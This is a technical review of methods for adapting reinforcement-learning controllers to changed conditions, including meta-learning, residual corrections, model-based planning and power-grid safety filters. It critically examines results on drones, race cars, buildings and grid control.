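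One way to address this risk is to train the policy in a model fitted to target data. Dai and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of walking in each condition, used the recordings to update a neural-network simulator, and fine-tuned the policy entirely in that simulator rather than on the robot. *QuadVerse* (2026) instead adds a learned correction to a conventional simulator and fine-tunes a four-legged robot's policy there. On the real robot, the fine-tuned policy followed commanded paths more closely than the original, especially in turns and figures of eight.

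Ordinary system identification is sometimes enough. In a simulated comparison by Dai and colleagues, a policy trained with the estimated load succeeded in 96% of test segments, compared with 97% for one trained with their learned model. But on a slippery floor, the same method estimated the friction coefficient as 0.89 instead of the true 0.25. The policy trained with that estimate failed in every segment, while the one trained with the learned model succeeded in 99%.

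The learned model failed where data were missing, as did the networks that Singh rebuilt. When all the data came from one policy, the model predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the full simulator. Dai and colleagues then varied the number of policies that collected the data while keeping the total at 40,000 transitions. The fine-tuned result scored 0.15 on a normalised scale with one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. Long predictions were also unreliable. Fine-tuning on 2-second runs predicted by the model gave a 94% success rate on the slippery floor, while 20-second runs gave 13%.

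Collecting varied data brings back some of the danger that offline learning is meant to avoid. Dai and colleagues used 20 policies for each condition on the real robot, where the standard policy failed all five of its test trials. They plan to work on safer data collection next. Power grids and buildings already record their normal operation, so using those records adds no risk. However, the records usually come from a single conventional controller, so their coverage may be as poor as that of data from a single policy.

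## Can meta-learning make a policy adapt during operation?

Fine-tuning took ten to thirty minutes on legged robots, and it would take far longer in a building, which produces data much more slowly. Meta-learning moves part of this work into the original training. Engineers train the policy on many related tasks, each a complete control problem such as walking with a particular load, and score how well it performs after a little experience with each one. Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate loss of performance after a change separately from the recovery that follows, and meta-learning mainly targets the recovery.

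*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compares three kinds of algorithm. Some update the policy's weights from a well-chosen starting point, some rely on the network's memory, and some estimate the current conditions and pass the estimate to the policy.

### A starting point that a few updates can correct

Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in 2017. It looks for initial weights θ from which one or a few gradient steps are enough. Let J_T(θ) be the return on task T and α the size of a step. The inner level adapts the weights to one task:

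θ_T = θ + α ∇J_T(θ)

The outer level chooses the starting weights by the average return after this step:

maximise over θ: E[J_T(θ_T)]

Randomised training would maximise E[J_T(θ)], the return before any adaptation. For the one-number controller, let the actuator strength b again be 1 or 2.2 with equal probability, and let the reward be −(1 − bk)², the negative squared error after one step from x = 1. Randomised training then selects k ≈ 0.55. In MAML with α = 0.1, the inner step multiplies the remaining error 1 − bk by 1 − 2αb², which is 0.8 for the weak actuator and 0.03 for the strong one. A single update therefore largely corrects the gain for the strong actuator from almost any start, so the outer level can choose a starting gain of k ≈ 0.996, close to the weak actuator's ideal gain of 1.

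The table gives the factor by which each control step multiplies the error.

| Actuator strength | k = 0.55, before update | After | k = 0.996, before update | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2.2 | −0.21 | −0.01 | −1.19 | −0.04 |
| 4 (not in training) | −1.2 | 2.6 | −3.0 | 6.6 |

After the update, the meta-learned gain is nearly perfect on both training actuators. Before the update, it makes the strong actuator diverge, whereas the cautious gain of 0.55 does not. MAML's objective doesn't include performance before the update, although a real plant has to get through that period without failing. With b = 4, the update makes the gain worse, because the step size suits only the training actuators.

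MAML is expensive because the outer level has to differentiate through the inner update, which requires second derivatives. A simpler relative called Reptile runs several ordinary updates on one task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result:

θ ← θ + η(θ_T − θ)

### Memory instead of weight updates

In RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, the weights stay fixed once training ends. The policy is a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from one step to the next:

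h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t), a(t−1), r(t−1))

The action depends on h(t), so the same reading can lead to different actions after different histories. During training, the network keeps its hidden state across several consecutive episodes of one task. The returns of all these episodes count, so the network can be rewarded for an action in the first episode that reveals something useful for later ones. The driverless shuttle that taps its brakes to test the road behaves this way.

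Because the formula includes the last reward, an operator has to compute the reward during operation. This is easy when the reward is based on a robot's tracking error, but harder when it depends on a cost that appears on next month's bill.

### Estimating the conditions

PEARL (Rakelly et al., 2019) separates the task estimate from the policy. An encoder network turns recent experience into a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that describes the task. The policy receives z along with its ordinary observation. The distribution is broad at first, so PEARL draws a value of z, acts as if it were correct, and uses the resulting experience to narrow the distribution.

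Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues developed for legged robots in 2021, trains a policy in a simulator, where the true conditions are known. In the first stage of training, an encoder compresses the simulated robot's load, friction and motor strength into a vector z, while the policy learns to walk using z. In the second stage, another network learns to estimate z from recent joint readings and commands alone. The real robot runs only the policy and this second network, so it does not need a measurement of its load, and its network weights stay fixed while it walks.

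### A drone picks up a parcel

A hypothetical 1 kg drone hovers with 9.8 N of thrust, then picks up a 0.5 kg parcel. The same thrust now provides only 6.5 m/s² of upward acceleration against gravity's 9.8 m/s², so the drone accelerates downward at 3.3 m/s². The policy has both its thrust command and the accelerometer reading of 6.5 m/s², and dividing 9.8 N by that reading gives the new mass of 1.5 kg.

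A single reading would be enough if there were no noise. Suppose instead that the drone takes 100 readings per second, that their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and that the thrust stays constant until the policy has its estimate.

| Time since pickup | Distance fallen | Estimated mass, ± one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | Under 1 mm | 1.30 to 1.77 kg |
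| 0.1 s | 1.6 cm | 1.43 to 1.58 kg |
| 0.5 s | 41 cm | 1.47 to 1.53 kg |
| 1 s | 1.6 m | 1.48 to 1.52 kg |

A tenth of a second is long enough to get a usable estimate, and if the drone waits longer, it loses a lot of height for a small gain in accuracy. A policy with memory would raise the thrust after the first readings and refine it afterwards. MAML would need a batch of flight data before its first update, and by then the drone might have hit the ground.

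During that tenth of a second, a steady downdraft can produce the same readings as the parcel. To tell them apart, the policy has to vary its thrust command, because an extra 1 N accelerates the loaded drone by 0.67 m/s² and the empty one by 1 m/s². Motors that have lost a third of their strength look exactly like the parcel in vertical flight, but this confusion is harmless because the policy should command 50% more thrust in either case. If the motors cannot deliver that much, the drone cannot stay in the air, however accurate the policy's estimate is.

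A less obvious danger is that old readings distort the estimate. If the estimate gives equal weight to every reading since take-off, it is only 1.02 kg after ten seconds of empty flight and half a second with the parcel. A recurrent policy can learn to weight readings this way if each simulated drone keeps the same mass for a whole training episode, since old readings are then as informative as new ones. Changing the mass partway through some episodes would teach the policy to discard old readings.

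### One policy for ten quadrotors

Hardware tests on a wide range of drones provide evidence that a policy can adapt through memory. In *RAPTOR* (2025), Eschmann, Albani and Loianno trained a single recurrent policy and flew it on ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg, with different motors, propellers, frames and flight computers. The policy sets the motor commands directly, and its 2,084 parameters are few enough to run on the small processors these drones already carry.

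The recurrent policy learned by imitation rather than through RL². A separate teacher policy was first trained on each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors with sampled physical parameters, and the recurrent policy then learned to imitate the teacher for the drone it was flying. It never receives the parameters, so it can match the right teacher only by inferring the drone's dynamics from how the drone responds. It does not have to recover mass or motor strength separately, since ratios such as thrust to weight are enough. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on one laptop, and the imitation stage took another 1.9 hours.

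Eschmann and colleagues report that the policy adapts within milliseconds to quadrotors it has never flown. It uses only data from the flight itself, whereas a policy specialised for one drone would need new system identification and full retraining. Nine of the ten real drones have thrust-to-weight ratios, motor delays and similar properties within the training range, and the tenth has a flexible frame that the simulator did not model. The team also flew the policy in wind, with mismatched propellers and while hitting the drone with a tool. They aimed for a training range broad enough to include almost any realistic quadrotor, so the main result concerns new drones within a known range.

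Mandi and colleagues cite work by Nagabandi and colleagues, who meta-trained a model of the dynamics rather than the policy. A very small legged robot used this model to adapt to different terrain and hardware conditions.

### Batteries in buildings

Meta-learning for energy systems has mostly used the first mechanism, and so far in simulation. In *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems*, Zangato, Osmani and Alizadeh (2026) trained policies to charge and discharge batteries in CityLearn, a building simulator. They grouped 632 buildings by consumption pattern, held one group back for testing, and used Reptile on the rest. Their version meta-learns the value function and the layers that process the readings, but starts the policy's final layers from random weights in each new building.

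| Starting point | Steps to reach a mean reward of −30 in a new building |
|---|---|
| Meta-learned | about 70,000 |
| Pre-trained on one building profile, then fine-tuned | about 250,000 |
| Random weights | about 400,000 |

The meta-learned initialisation reduced the data needed by a factor of about 3.6 compared with fine-tuning. After adaptation, it cut electricity costs by 14% relative to a rule-based controller, while plain Reptile cut them by 13%. The other methods' costs ranged from 5% below the rule-based controller's to 2% above. An RL² policy was stable but hardly improved with experience.

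Seventy thousand steps is still far too many for adaptation during operation. They would take eight years at one decision per hour, and about eight months at one every five minutes. Because its final layers start out random, the controller would also be almost untrained when it began operating in an occupied building. The study demonstrates faster training in a simulator of the new building, if one is available.

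### Restoring power after a blackout

Grid operators have even less time. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026) deals with a local network that a storm has cut off from the main grid. The policy has six hours to reconnect 15 critical loads, such as hospitals, using a battery, a microturbine, solar panels and a wind turbine. The simulated network has 13 buses and a fixed topology. The team generated 60 tasks that differ in how much power each load needs, used 32 for meta-training and drew the test tasks from the other 28.

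Within each task, the method improves the policy with evolution strategies, which try many randomly altered copies of the weights and move towards those that score well. Between tasks, it applies Reptile's rule with a step size of 1/m after task m, so each new starting point is the average of the weights adapted to all earlier tasks. The closest method to plain fine-tuning in the comparison is a "warm start", which passes on only the weights from the latest task.

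| Method | Average interruption per load | Load restored |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned start | 135 min | 96% |
| Model predictive control | 185 min | 82% |
| MAML | 204 min | 44% |
| Warm start | 230 min | 68% |

These are averages over 15 scenarios. The meta-learned policy adapted in 2 to 4 episodes, compared with 15 to 20 for standard reinforcement learning. Each episode is a complete six-hour blackout, so this adaptation, too, has to happen in a simulator, after the operators have learned which loads need power and before they restore them.

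Results for six individual tasks partly explain the advantage. Before fine-tuning, the warm start scored more than 250 points below a policy trained from scratch on three of the six tasks, while the meta-learned start fell behind on only one, by 69 points. Ul Abdeen and colleagues describe the meta-learned start's initial advantage as positive in all cases, overlooking that task. After fine-tuning, both approaches beat training from scratch on all six tasks, and the warm start slightly outscored the meta-learned start on one. Averaging over earlier tasks therefore mattered most at the start.

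MAML's poor result is weak evidence against MAML, because the choice of inner algorithm may account for much of the difference between it and the new method. MAML used a gradient-based algorithm for its inner updates, whereas the new method used evolution strategies. In a separate test on this problem, evolution strategies without meta-learning clearly beat two gradient-based algorithms.

In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for emergency control of a larger simulated grid with 300 buses. As in the third mechanism, the policy's behaviour depends on a short list of latent variables. They report that the policy adapted faster to new operating conditions and performed better than ordinary deep reinforcement learning and model predictive control.

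### Test tasks outside the training range

A meta-learned policy's ability to adapt depends on the tasks it trained on. Zangato and colleagues tested this with a second, more varied set of buildings, sorted into groups by their distance from a reference group. When the training and test buildings had similar consumption patterns, the meta-learned policies quickly overtook a policy trained from scratch. At a medium distance, they remained competitive but needed more steps. For the two most distant groups, they did worse than the policy trained from scratch.

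In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested meta-learned policies on tasks progressively further from those used in training. In one simulation, a four-legged robot searches for a target without being given its position, and earns a reward only when it gets close. The target was at most 0.5 units from the start in training. In the first test band it was 0.5 to 0.55 units away, and later bands extended to 0.7. Standard meta-learned policies got steadily worse from band to band, because they had learned to search efficiently within 0.5 units and training had never required them to search further.

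A calculation in the paper shows why this failure can be severe. A policy that visits a given spot with probability 0.1 per episode needs ten episodes on average to find a target there, but one that never visits the spot will never find the target, however many episodes it runs. Poor adaptation outside the range can therefore result from failing to collect the right data, even when the policy would respond correctly to that data.

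Their method, DiAMetR, prepares for tasks beyond the training set. It trains several adaptive policies, each against the worst distribution of tasks q within a distance ε of the training distribution:

minimise over π: max over q of E[Regret(π, T)], with T drawn from q and D(p_train‖q) ≤ ε

Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return on a task, and D measures how far q departs from the training distribution. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary meta-learning, while larger values make the policy explore more widely. DiAMetR generates unseen tasks by learning a generative model of the training tasks and drawing unusual samples from it. In new conditions, it tries the different policies in turn and increasingly favours those that achieve the highest returns.

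Across four simulated robot tasks, DiAMetR matched or beat three standard methods. Its performance fell with distance from the training range, but more slowly than theirs, so its lead grew. Always using the policy with the largest ε hurt performance when the shift was small, which justifies keeping several policies.

DiAMetR had 250 rounds of experience in the new conditions to choose its policy, and Ajay and colleagues gave the other methods the same amount for fine-tuning. For the four-legged robot, this is 500 episodes, or 100,000 steps, during which the shifted distribution must stay the same. A four-hour line outage would end long before that many steps were completed.

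The designers also have to know what form the shift will take. In the test with changing wind, the generative model represents differences between tasks as a term added to the robot's movement, which is how the simulated wind acts. An added term cannot represent the effect of the parcel on the drone, which changes how strongly each command acts. In the tasks with hidden targets, performance dropped when the team replaced their specially structured model with a general-purpose one. DiAMetR can therefore extend a range of known variations, but it offers little protection against a kind of change that its designers did not build into the model.

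### Meta-learning against fine-tuning

Much simpler training may work as well as meta-learning. Mandi and colleagues trained one policy on many tasks at once, without an inner level, and then fine-tuned it on a new task. They compared this with Reptile, PEARL and RL² on video games and a simulated robot arm, using each algorithm where it was technically suitable.

Mandi and colleagues conclude that simple pre-training with fine-tuning equals or beats meta-learning and takes less computation. They compared it with three meta-learning methods, Reptile, RL² and PEARL. In a Procgen game with up to 10,000 training levels, the policy pre-trained on many levels and then fine-tuned learned 20 new ones fastest and ended with the highest score. Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve over 2 million steps. When a robot arm trained on ten tasks, such as picking up cups, had to learn an eleventh,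 fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and clearly better than PEARL. On unseen Atari games, training from scratch was competitive with all the pre-trained policies.

They restrict this conclusion to new tasks, as opposed to new *variations* of one task, such as a different friction coefficient. Most shifts in a cyber-physical system are variations, and the difference matters for policies that rely on context. In the robot-arm experiments, one camera image showed which task the arm faced, so PEARL did not need to learn from its recent experience. A drone's position and speed do not reveal a parcel at the moment of pickup, so its policy has a strong reason to use the preceding readings. The failures of PEARL and RL² in this study are therefore weak evidence about adaptation to a hidden load.

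They are more relevant to methods that update weights, for which fine-tuning is the direct alternative. Mandi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pre-training on many variations, followed by fine-tuning, matched meta-learning on standard simulated control tasks. The 2026 energy studies do not overturn this result, because their baselines are weaker. Zangato and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that had trained on a single building profile, and the warm start in the blackout study carried over weights last adapted to a single task. A comparison with a policy trained jointly on all the training buildings, or on all 32 blackout tasks, and then fine-tuned with the same amount of data would have shown how much of the improvement came from meta-learning and how much from the variety of the training tasks.

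## What do physical models and safety filters add to a learned policy?

Fine-tuned and meta-learned policies must learn the effects of a change from data, although some of those effects follow from known physics. The power flow equations, for example, hold for every grid layout. A hybrid controller combines such knowledge with learning. Its learned part may correct a conventional controller, supply a planner's model or goal, or propose actions that a model then checks.

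### A learned correction on top of a conventional controller

Residual reinforcement learning keeps a conventional controller and adds a learned correction to its command:

u = u_base + u_learned

In the one-number controller, suppose engineers designed u_base = −x for an actuator of strength b = 1, but the real strength is 1.5. The conventional controller alone then multiplies the error by −0.5 at each step. Adding a correction of +x/3 lowers the total gain to 2/3, which removes the error in one step.

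Engineers usually limit the size of the network's correction. With b = 1 and a limit of 0.1, even the worst possible network can push x no further than 0.1 from zero. But the limit also restricts how much the correction can help. With b = 2.2, the conventional controller diverges, and a correction of at most 0.1 can stop this only while the error is below 1.1. A biased sensor affects both the controller and the network, because both use the same reading.

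Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. They show that the system ends up in a region around its target, with a bound on the region's size that grows linearly with the correction's limit, and conclude that the learned policy cannot destabilise the loop. But the proof assumes that the mismatch between the model and the plant stays below a fixed bound. In the example with b = 2.2, the mismatch is 1.2u, which grows with the error, so no such bound holds.

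They applied the method to a vehicle powertrain, where play between gear teeth makes the body shake when the torque changes abruptly. The conventional part is an H₂ controller, which engineers design from a linear model to keep the average response to disturbances small. Training varied the simulated masses, damping and gear play by ±50%. The table gives the tracking error in simulation, with standard deviations.

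| Simulated powertrains | Hybrid | Learned policy alone | Conventional controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model, no gear play | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 100 random variants | 0.70 ± 0.31 | 0.95 ± 0.34 | 0.65 ± 0.50 |
| 256 extreme combinations | 1.09 ± 0.41 | 1.48 ± 0.66 | 1.67 ± 1.31 |

The hybrid beat the learned policy on every variant, but it beat the conventional controller only on the extreme combinations, where the gain was large. On ordinary variants, the conventional controller had a slightly lower average error but occasional large failures. All these variants lay within the training range, so the comparison doesn't show how the controllers perform outside it. Yonezawa and colleagues also ran the simulation-trained policy on a laboratory powertrain without further tuning and report a successful transfer.

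### A race car with and without the correction

*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) compares a hybrid controller with conventional control alone and a purely learned policy on a real 1:10-scale race car. The best conventional controller, MAP, steers towards a point further along a planned racing line and uses a table of tyre behaviour. The hybrid adds a learned correction to MAP that can change the steering by up to 0.15 radians and raise the speed by up to 2 m/s. The correction was trained on the real car, so this experiment involves no simulator gap.

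| Controller | Track C, high-grip tyres | Track C, low-grip tyres | Track Y, high-grip tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 11.95 s | 13.25 s | 10.04 s |
| MAP | 10.50 s | 13.45 s | 8.62 s |
| MAP with learned correction | 9.56 s | 12.50 s | 7.97 s |
| Learned policy alone | 9.97 s | – | – |

These are mean lap times. The hybrid needed one battery charge of training, or 20 to 33 minutes, while the purely learned policy needed 82 minutes and was still 4% slower. After a single charge, the purely learned policy was still slower than MAP. The conventional controller therefore mainly saved training time.

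The hybrid traded some reliability for speed. MAP completed its 20 test laps in every condition without leaving the track. The hybrid crossed the boundary nine times in total, mostly by clipping corners, before completing 20 clean laps in each of its nine runs.

The team trained a new correction for each combination of track and tyres, so the lap times in the table do not measure robustness to a shift. When the team tested three corrections from track C on track Y without further training, one beat MAP's lap time after a single collision. The other two left the track so often that the team stopped the test. MAP alone could drive track Y safely, so the learned correction made a working controller unreliable. A limit on the correction did not prevent this, because an extra 2 m/s is enough to miss a corner.

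Training on track Y for another battery charge brought the mean lap time to 7.93 seconds, almost the same as after training there from scratch. Hildisch and colleagues describe the improvement as 4.7%, but the two averages they report differ by 0.5%.

Corrections can also be learned in simulation. *RLPP* (2025) describes a correction for the same type of car that improved a simpler conventional controller without training on the real vehicle, although Hildisch and colleagues note that the corrected controller remained slower than the best conventional methods. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2026) uses a digital twin to train a correction for a robot arm whose conventional controller relies on an inaccurate model of the arm's geometry.

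### Planning with a learned model

Model-based reinforcement learning fits a model f̂ of the plant to data and uses it to choose actions. One common version repeats the following calculation at every step:

choose u(t), …, u(t+H−1) to minimise Σ cost(x̂, u), where x̂(t+1) = f̂(x̂(t), u(t))

The controller carries out only the first action of each plan. This is model predictive control with a learned model. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between the two approaches blurry.

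If the plant changes, the controller can refit the model without training a new policy. In the one-number example, a controller that plans with the estimate b̂ chooses u = −x/b̂. When b jumps from 1 to 2.2, the first action overshoots, but the controller can then calculate the new b from the measured change in x, and its second action removes the error.

Refitting works only for changes that the model's equation can represent. If readings arrive one step late, the calculation attributes each change in x to the wrong action. A constant sensor bias β is harder to find, because it shifts every reading equally, so the readings still change by exactly bu. The model then predicts the readings perfectly even though x settles at −β. A planner can also exploit errors in the model, just as a policy exploits errors in a simulator, because it searches for actions with good predicted results.

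Mulayim and colleagues tested this kind of controller in the occupied house in Indiana. It and the conventional predictive controller both learned a simplified thermal model from the house's data. They differed mainly in that the reinforcement learning version also learned its cost function, while an engineer tuned the conventional controller's. The reinforcement learning version saved 20.9% of energy and the conventional one 18.1%, but these figures were too uncertain to rank the two methods. The team estimates that a new house would take about six days of work for the reinforcement learning version and nine for the conventional one, including four days of installation for each.

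The learned version plans the heat pump's electric power, but it can only change the setting of the thermostat, which then determines the power. More data would not necessarily remove this mismatch. The team also had to abandon its first choice of algorithm, which was unworkable in the house. One of the three discomfort reports came during the initial adaptation period.

The house test did not include a model-free policy, but Mulayim and colleagues cite a commercial building testbed that compared one, soft actor-critic, with a predictive controller whose model was fitted to data. The predictive controller saved over 50% of energy and soft actor-critic saved 48%. The predictive controller's savings depended on the structure of its model. It also needed more computation during operation, while soft actor-critic needed more training beforehand. Many failures of the tested controllers came from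 communication errors, which neither method addresses.

### Predictive control with a learned cost or value

A planner that looks only H steps ahead ignores everything after that. A learned value function V can estimate the later return from the state in which the plan ends:

choose u(0), …, u(H−1) to maximise Σ γⁱ r(xᵢ, uᵢ) + γᴴ V(x_H), with i from 0 to H−1

Suppose a battery holds 1 kWh, which can be sold for 20 cents now or 40 cents in the evening. A planner with a one-hour horizon and no value function sells immediately, because stored energy has no value at the end of its plan. If a learned value function V assigns 40 cents to a stored kilowatt-hour, the planner keeps it. When a new tariff lowers the evening price to 15 cents, V still assigns 40, and the planner loses 5 cents by waiting. Updating the physical model would not correct this error, because the outdated price is in V.

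Learning can also adjust the cost function that the planner minimises within its horizon. In *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023) place a predictive controller inside the policy and train the whole system by reinforcement learning. The controller's optimiser must be differentiable so that the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the cost function would alter the chosen action. They tested the method in drone racing, in simulation and on real drones, and report that the planner's short forecast helps in conditions outside the training distribution. The forecast still depends on a model of the drone, so an unmodelled load would affect it.

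*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2026) describes a controller by Brito and colleagues in which a learned policy supplies a target speed and model predictive control plans the movement. The controller outperformed model predictive control alone, but its learned policy observes only the vehicles directly ahead and behind, so the target speed can fail to account for a car approaching from the side.

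### Checking each action before carrying it out

A safety filter, such as the simulation check in the tests by de Jong and colleagues, leaves the policy unchanged and simulates each action ã that it proposes. For a power grid, the rule can be

a = ã if the highest predicted line loading is at most ρ_max; otherwise a = a fallback action

The fallback is often to do nothing, and ρ_max is usually 1 or slightly less. The filter can stop a bad action regardless of its cause, which might be an unfamiliar input or a policy that has memorised a training day.

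An outdated model can make the filter approve a dangerous action. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 80 MW, together carry 120 MW between two regions. The policy proposes to disconnect line 3. The filter's records show all three lines in service, so it predicts 60 MW on each of the remaining two, or 75% of the limit. But line 2 is already out, so after the switch line 1 has to carry the full 120 MW, or 150% of its limit. The filter could have caught the error beforehand if it had compared its records with the meter readings, which would have been 60, 0 and 60 MW instead of the expected 40 MW on each line.

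Biased sensors cause smaller errors that are harder to find. If the measured demand is 5% too low, the filter may predict a loading of 97% when the actual loading will be 102%. Setting ρ_max to 0.95 would block this action, but when the measurements are correct, it would also block harmless ones.

Even with the right topology and exact sensors, checking a single step does not cover later consequences. Several line disconnections may each keep all loadings within their limits for five minutes but together leave the grid too weak for the evening peak.

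### How a correct filter can block the solution

Suppose a line is at 110% of its limit. One switching action would lower this to 103%, and a second would then lower it to 90%. The filter rejects the first action because 103% is still above the limit, so the line stays at 110%. In Grid2Op, a line that remains overloaded for three consecutive steps disconnects automatically, so the filter can cause the outage it is meant to prevent even when all its forecasts are correct.

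A policy without memory that always gives the same answer to the same readings will propose the rejected action again, and the filter will reject it again. This can continue for as long as the situation lasts. To prevent it, the filter can compare each action with doing nothing and accept it if it lowers the highest loading. The filter can also simulate several steps, so that it can accept a brief overload that the next action removes. De Jong and colleagues avoided the problem by letting an expert program take over whenever a line was already overloaded.

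### A claim of transfer to a larger grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, claims that a filter lets a policy trained on a 14-bus grid control a much larger one without retraining. The learned policy proposes actions, and the filter simulates them one step ahead. All tests took place in Grid2Op, with episodes of at most 200 steps.

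| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no filter | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Filter only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two-level policy, no filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Every controller survived all 200 steps, including the two without a filter. The full method's peak loading was only 0.01 below the ordinary unfiltered policy's. The filter may have helped the two-level policy, whose peak loading was 0.98 without it, but the comparison doesn't show that the filter made the transfer possible.

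The test was probably too easy. At five minutes per step, 200 steps last less than 17 hours. In other Grid2Op tests, a controller that never acts survived an average of 847 steps on a 14-bus grid (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026, *Learning to Run Power Networks*). On a 118-substation grid where an opponent program disconnects lines, it survived a median of 229 steps (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024, *HUGO*). Malik doesn't include such a controller, so it is unclear whether the learned policies contributed anything.

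It is also unclear how the policy could run on the larger grid. Malik describes an ordinary neural network that takes the loading of each line, among other readings, and gives one output for each possible action. The appendix limits the actions to doing nothing or disconnecting one line, so a 20-line grid needs 21 outputs and the larger, 59-line grid needs 60. The larger grid also needs more inputs. Malik says the same type of action applies to every grid, but doesn't explain where the weights for the additional inputs and outputs come from. If those weights were untrained, the experiment did not transfer a complete policy.

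The line-outage test provides better evidence for the filter, but it used the 14-bus training grid. Over 20 episodes, the ordinary policy survived an average of 50 steps without a filter and 158 with one. The two-level policy with a filter survived all 200 steps, and the filter rejected an average of only 0.25 actions per episode. The filter clearly helped the ordinary policy. It probably explains little of the two-level policy's success, because it rarely intervened, though the test did not include a two-level policy without a filter for comparison.

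Part of the filter's benefit may come from blocking harmful actions. If the policy can only disconnect lines, rejecting its actions brings it closer to doing nothing, which may be a good choice on this grid. The filter did not keep the grid within its limits, since peak loading still averaged 1.14 for the filtered ordinary policy. The fallback can't remove an overload that the outage has already caused.

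Several details in the paper also conflict. The loading limit is 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix. The fallback is the nearest safe action in one description and doing nothing in another. The "filter only" controller proposes random actions in the appendix, but elsewhere it is the ordinary policy with a filter. The paper also contains a leftover note about replacing its figures. Until someone repeats the experiment with a documented network and longer episodes, the result is weak evidence for transfer between grids.

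### Using simulation to choose the action

Physical knowledge can also help a controller find good actions, which a filter that only rejects proposals cannot do. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, train a graph neural network on simulated outcomes to predict R̂(a), the highest line loading one step after action a. When the grid is close to its limits, the controller keeps only the actions with the lowest predictions. It then chooses among them with probability

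p(a) ∝ exp(ℓ(a) − β R̂(a)/τ)

Here ℓ(a) is the policy's score for the action, β sets the weight of the prediction, and a smaller τ increases the effect of differences in loading. With β = 1 and τ = 0.1, an action with a predicted loading of 0.9 gains a factor of e², or about 7.4, over one with a predicted loading of 1.1. The policy can still choose the second action if it scores that action highly enough.

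Dogoulis and Cordy tested the method on three simulated grids, running each for five unseen weeks of 2,017 steps per week. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the computing time per step in brackets.

| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with predicted loadings | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 1,679 (0.009 ms) | 2,017 (0.032 ms) | Simulating every action: 2,017 (0.19 ms) |
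| 36 substations | 1,391 (4.1 ms) | 1,774 (0.92 ms) | Simulating every action: steps not given (184 ms) |
| 118 substations | 113 (18 ms) | 435 (32 ms) | Specialised competition agent: 718 (81 ms) |

The predictions increased survival by 20% on the smallest grid and 28% on the middle one, and nearly quadrupled it on the largest. But 435 steps is only a day and a half of a seven-day run, whereas the specialised agent lasted two and a half days. Five episodes per grid also leave considerable uncertainty.

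On the 36-substation grid, the method earned 94.6% as much reward as simulating every action and was about 200 times faster. The speedup matters more for training and for searches over several steps, where the number of action sequences multiplies, than for single decisions, which are minutes apart.

This controller gets its physics from a learned prediction rather than from the power-flow equations. The prediction can therefore be wrong on an unfamiliar layout, and the policy cannot choose a good action that the prediction excludes. Dogoulis and Cordy evaluate their method on new weeks of the grids used for training, although they write that it generalises across grids. The network also learns a separate description of each action, so it has no description of the new actions on another grid.

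Lehna and colleagues use the simulator directly. Their earlier agent ranks actions with a learned policy and simulates them in that order until one keeps every line below 95% of its limit. The new version also searches 500 stored layouts of the whole grid when the most heavily loaded line is at 85% to 95% of its limit. On the 118-substation grid, this raised the median survival from 988 to 1,232 of 2,016 steps, with only slightly more computing time. A version of the earlier agent that started acting at 85% survived 806 steps, so the improvement did not come from intervening sooner. Because all these agents check actions by simulation, the experiment doesn't measure how much the check contributes.

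Zetto and colleagues look further ahead with a method based on AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with tree search to play board games. For each decision, it runs up to 250 simulations and builds a tree of possible futures. In state s, the search next tries the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average result of the action so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N(s) counts all tries from this state, and N(s,a) counts the tries of this action. Suppose action A has an average result of 0.6 after eight tries and action B has 0.5 after one. With c = 1 and both probabilities at 0.5, A scores 0.77 and B scores 1.25, so the search tries B next because B has been tried less often.

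On the simulated 14-bus grid, the best version survived an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps (98.4%), compared with 7,403 (91.8%) for a strong PPO agent that also uses hand-written rules. Most of this gain may have come from a different reward. With its original reward, the search survived 7,486 steps, only 83 more than PPO. The best version receives 1 point for every step the grid stays in operation, and Zetto and colleagues report no PPO agent trained with that reward. Each figure is also the highest point on its training curve, which favours lucky results.

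The search needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for PPO. Zetto and colleagues do not report the computing time per decision, which operators would need to know before using up to 250 simulations on a larger grid. Learning contributed little to the search itself, since a version with neither a learned policy nor a value estimate in its tree survived 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 for the guided version in the same test. A version with a learned value function was so slow that it completed only 20 to 30 million training steps in 72 hours.

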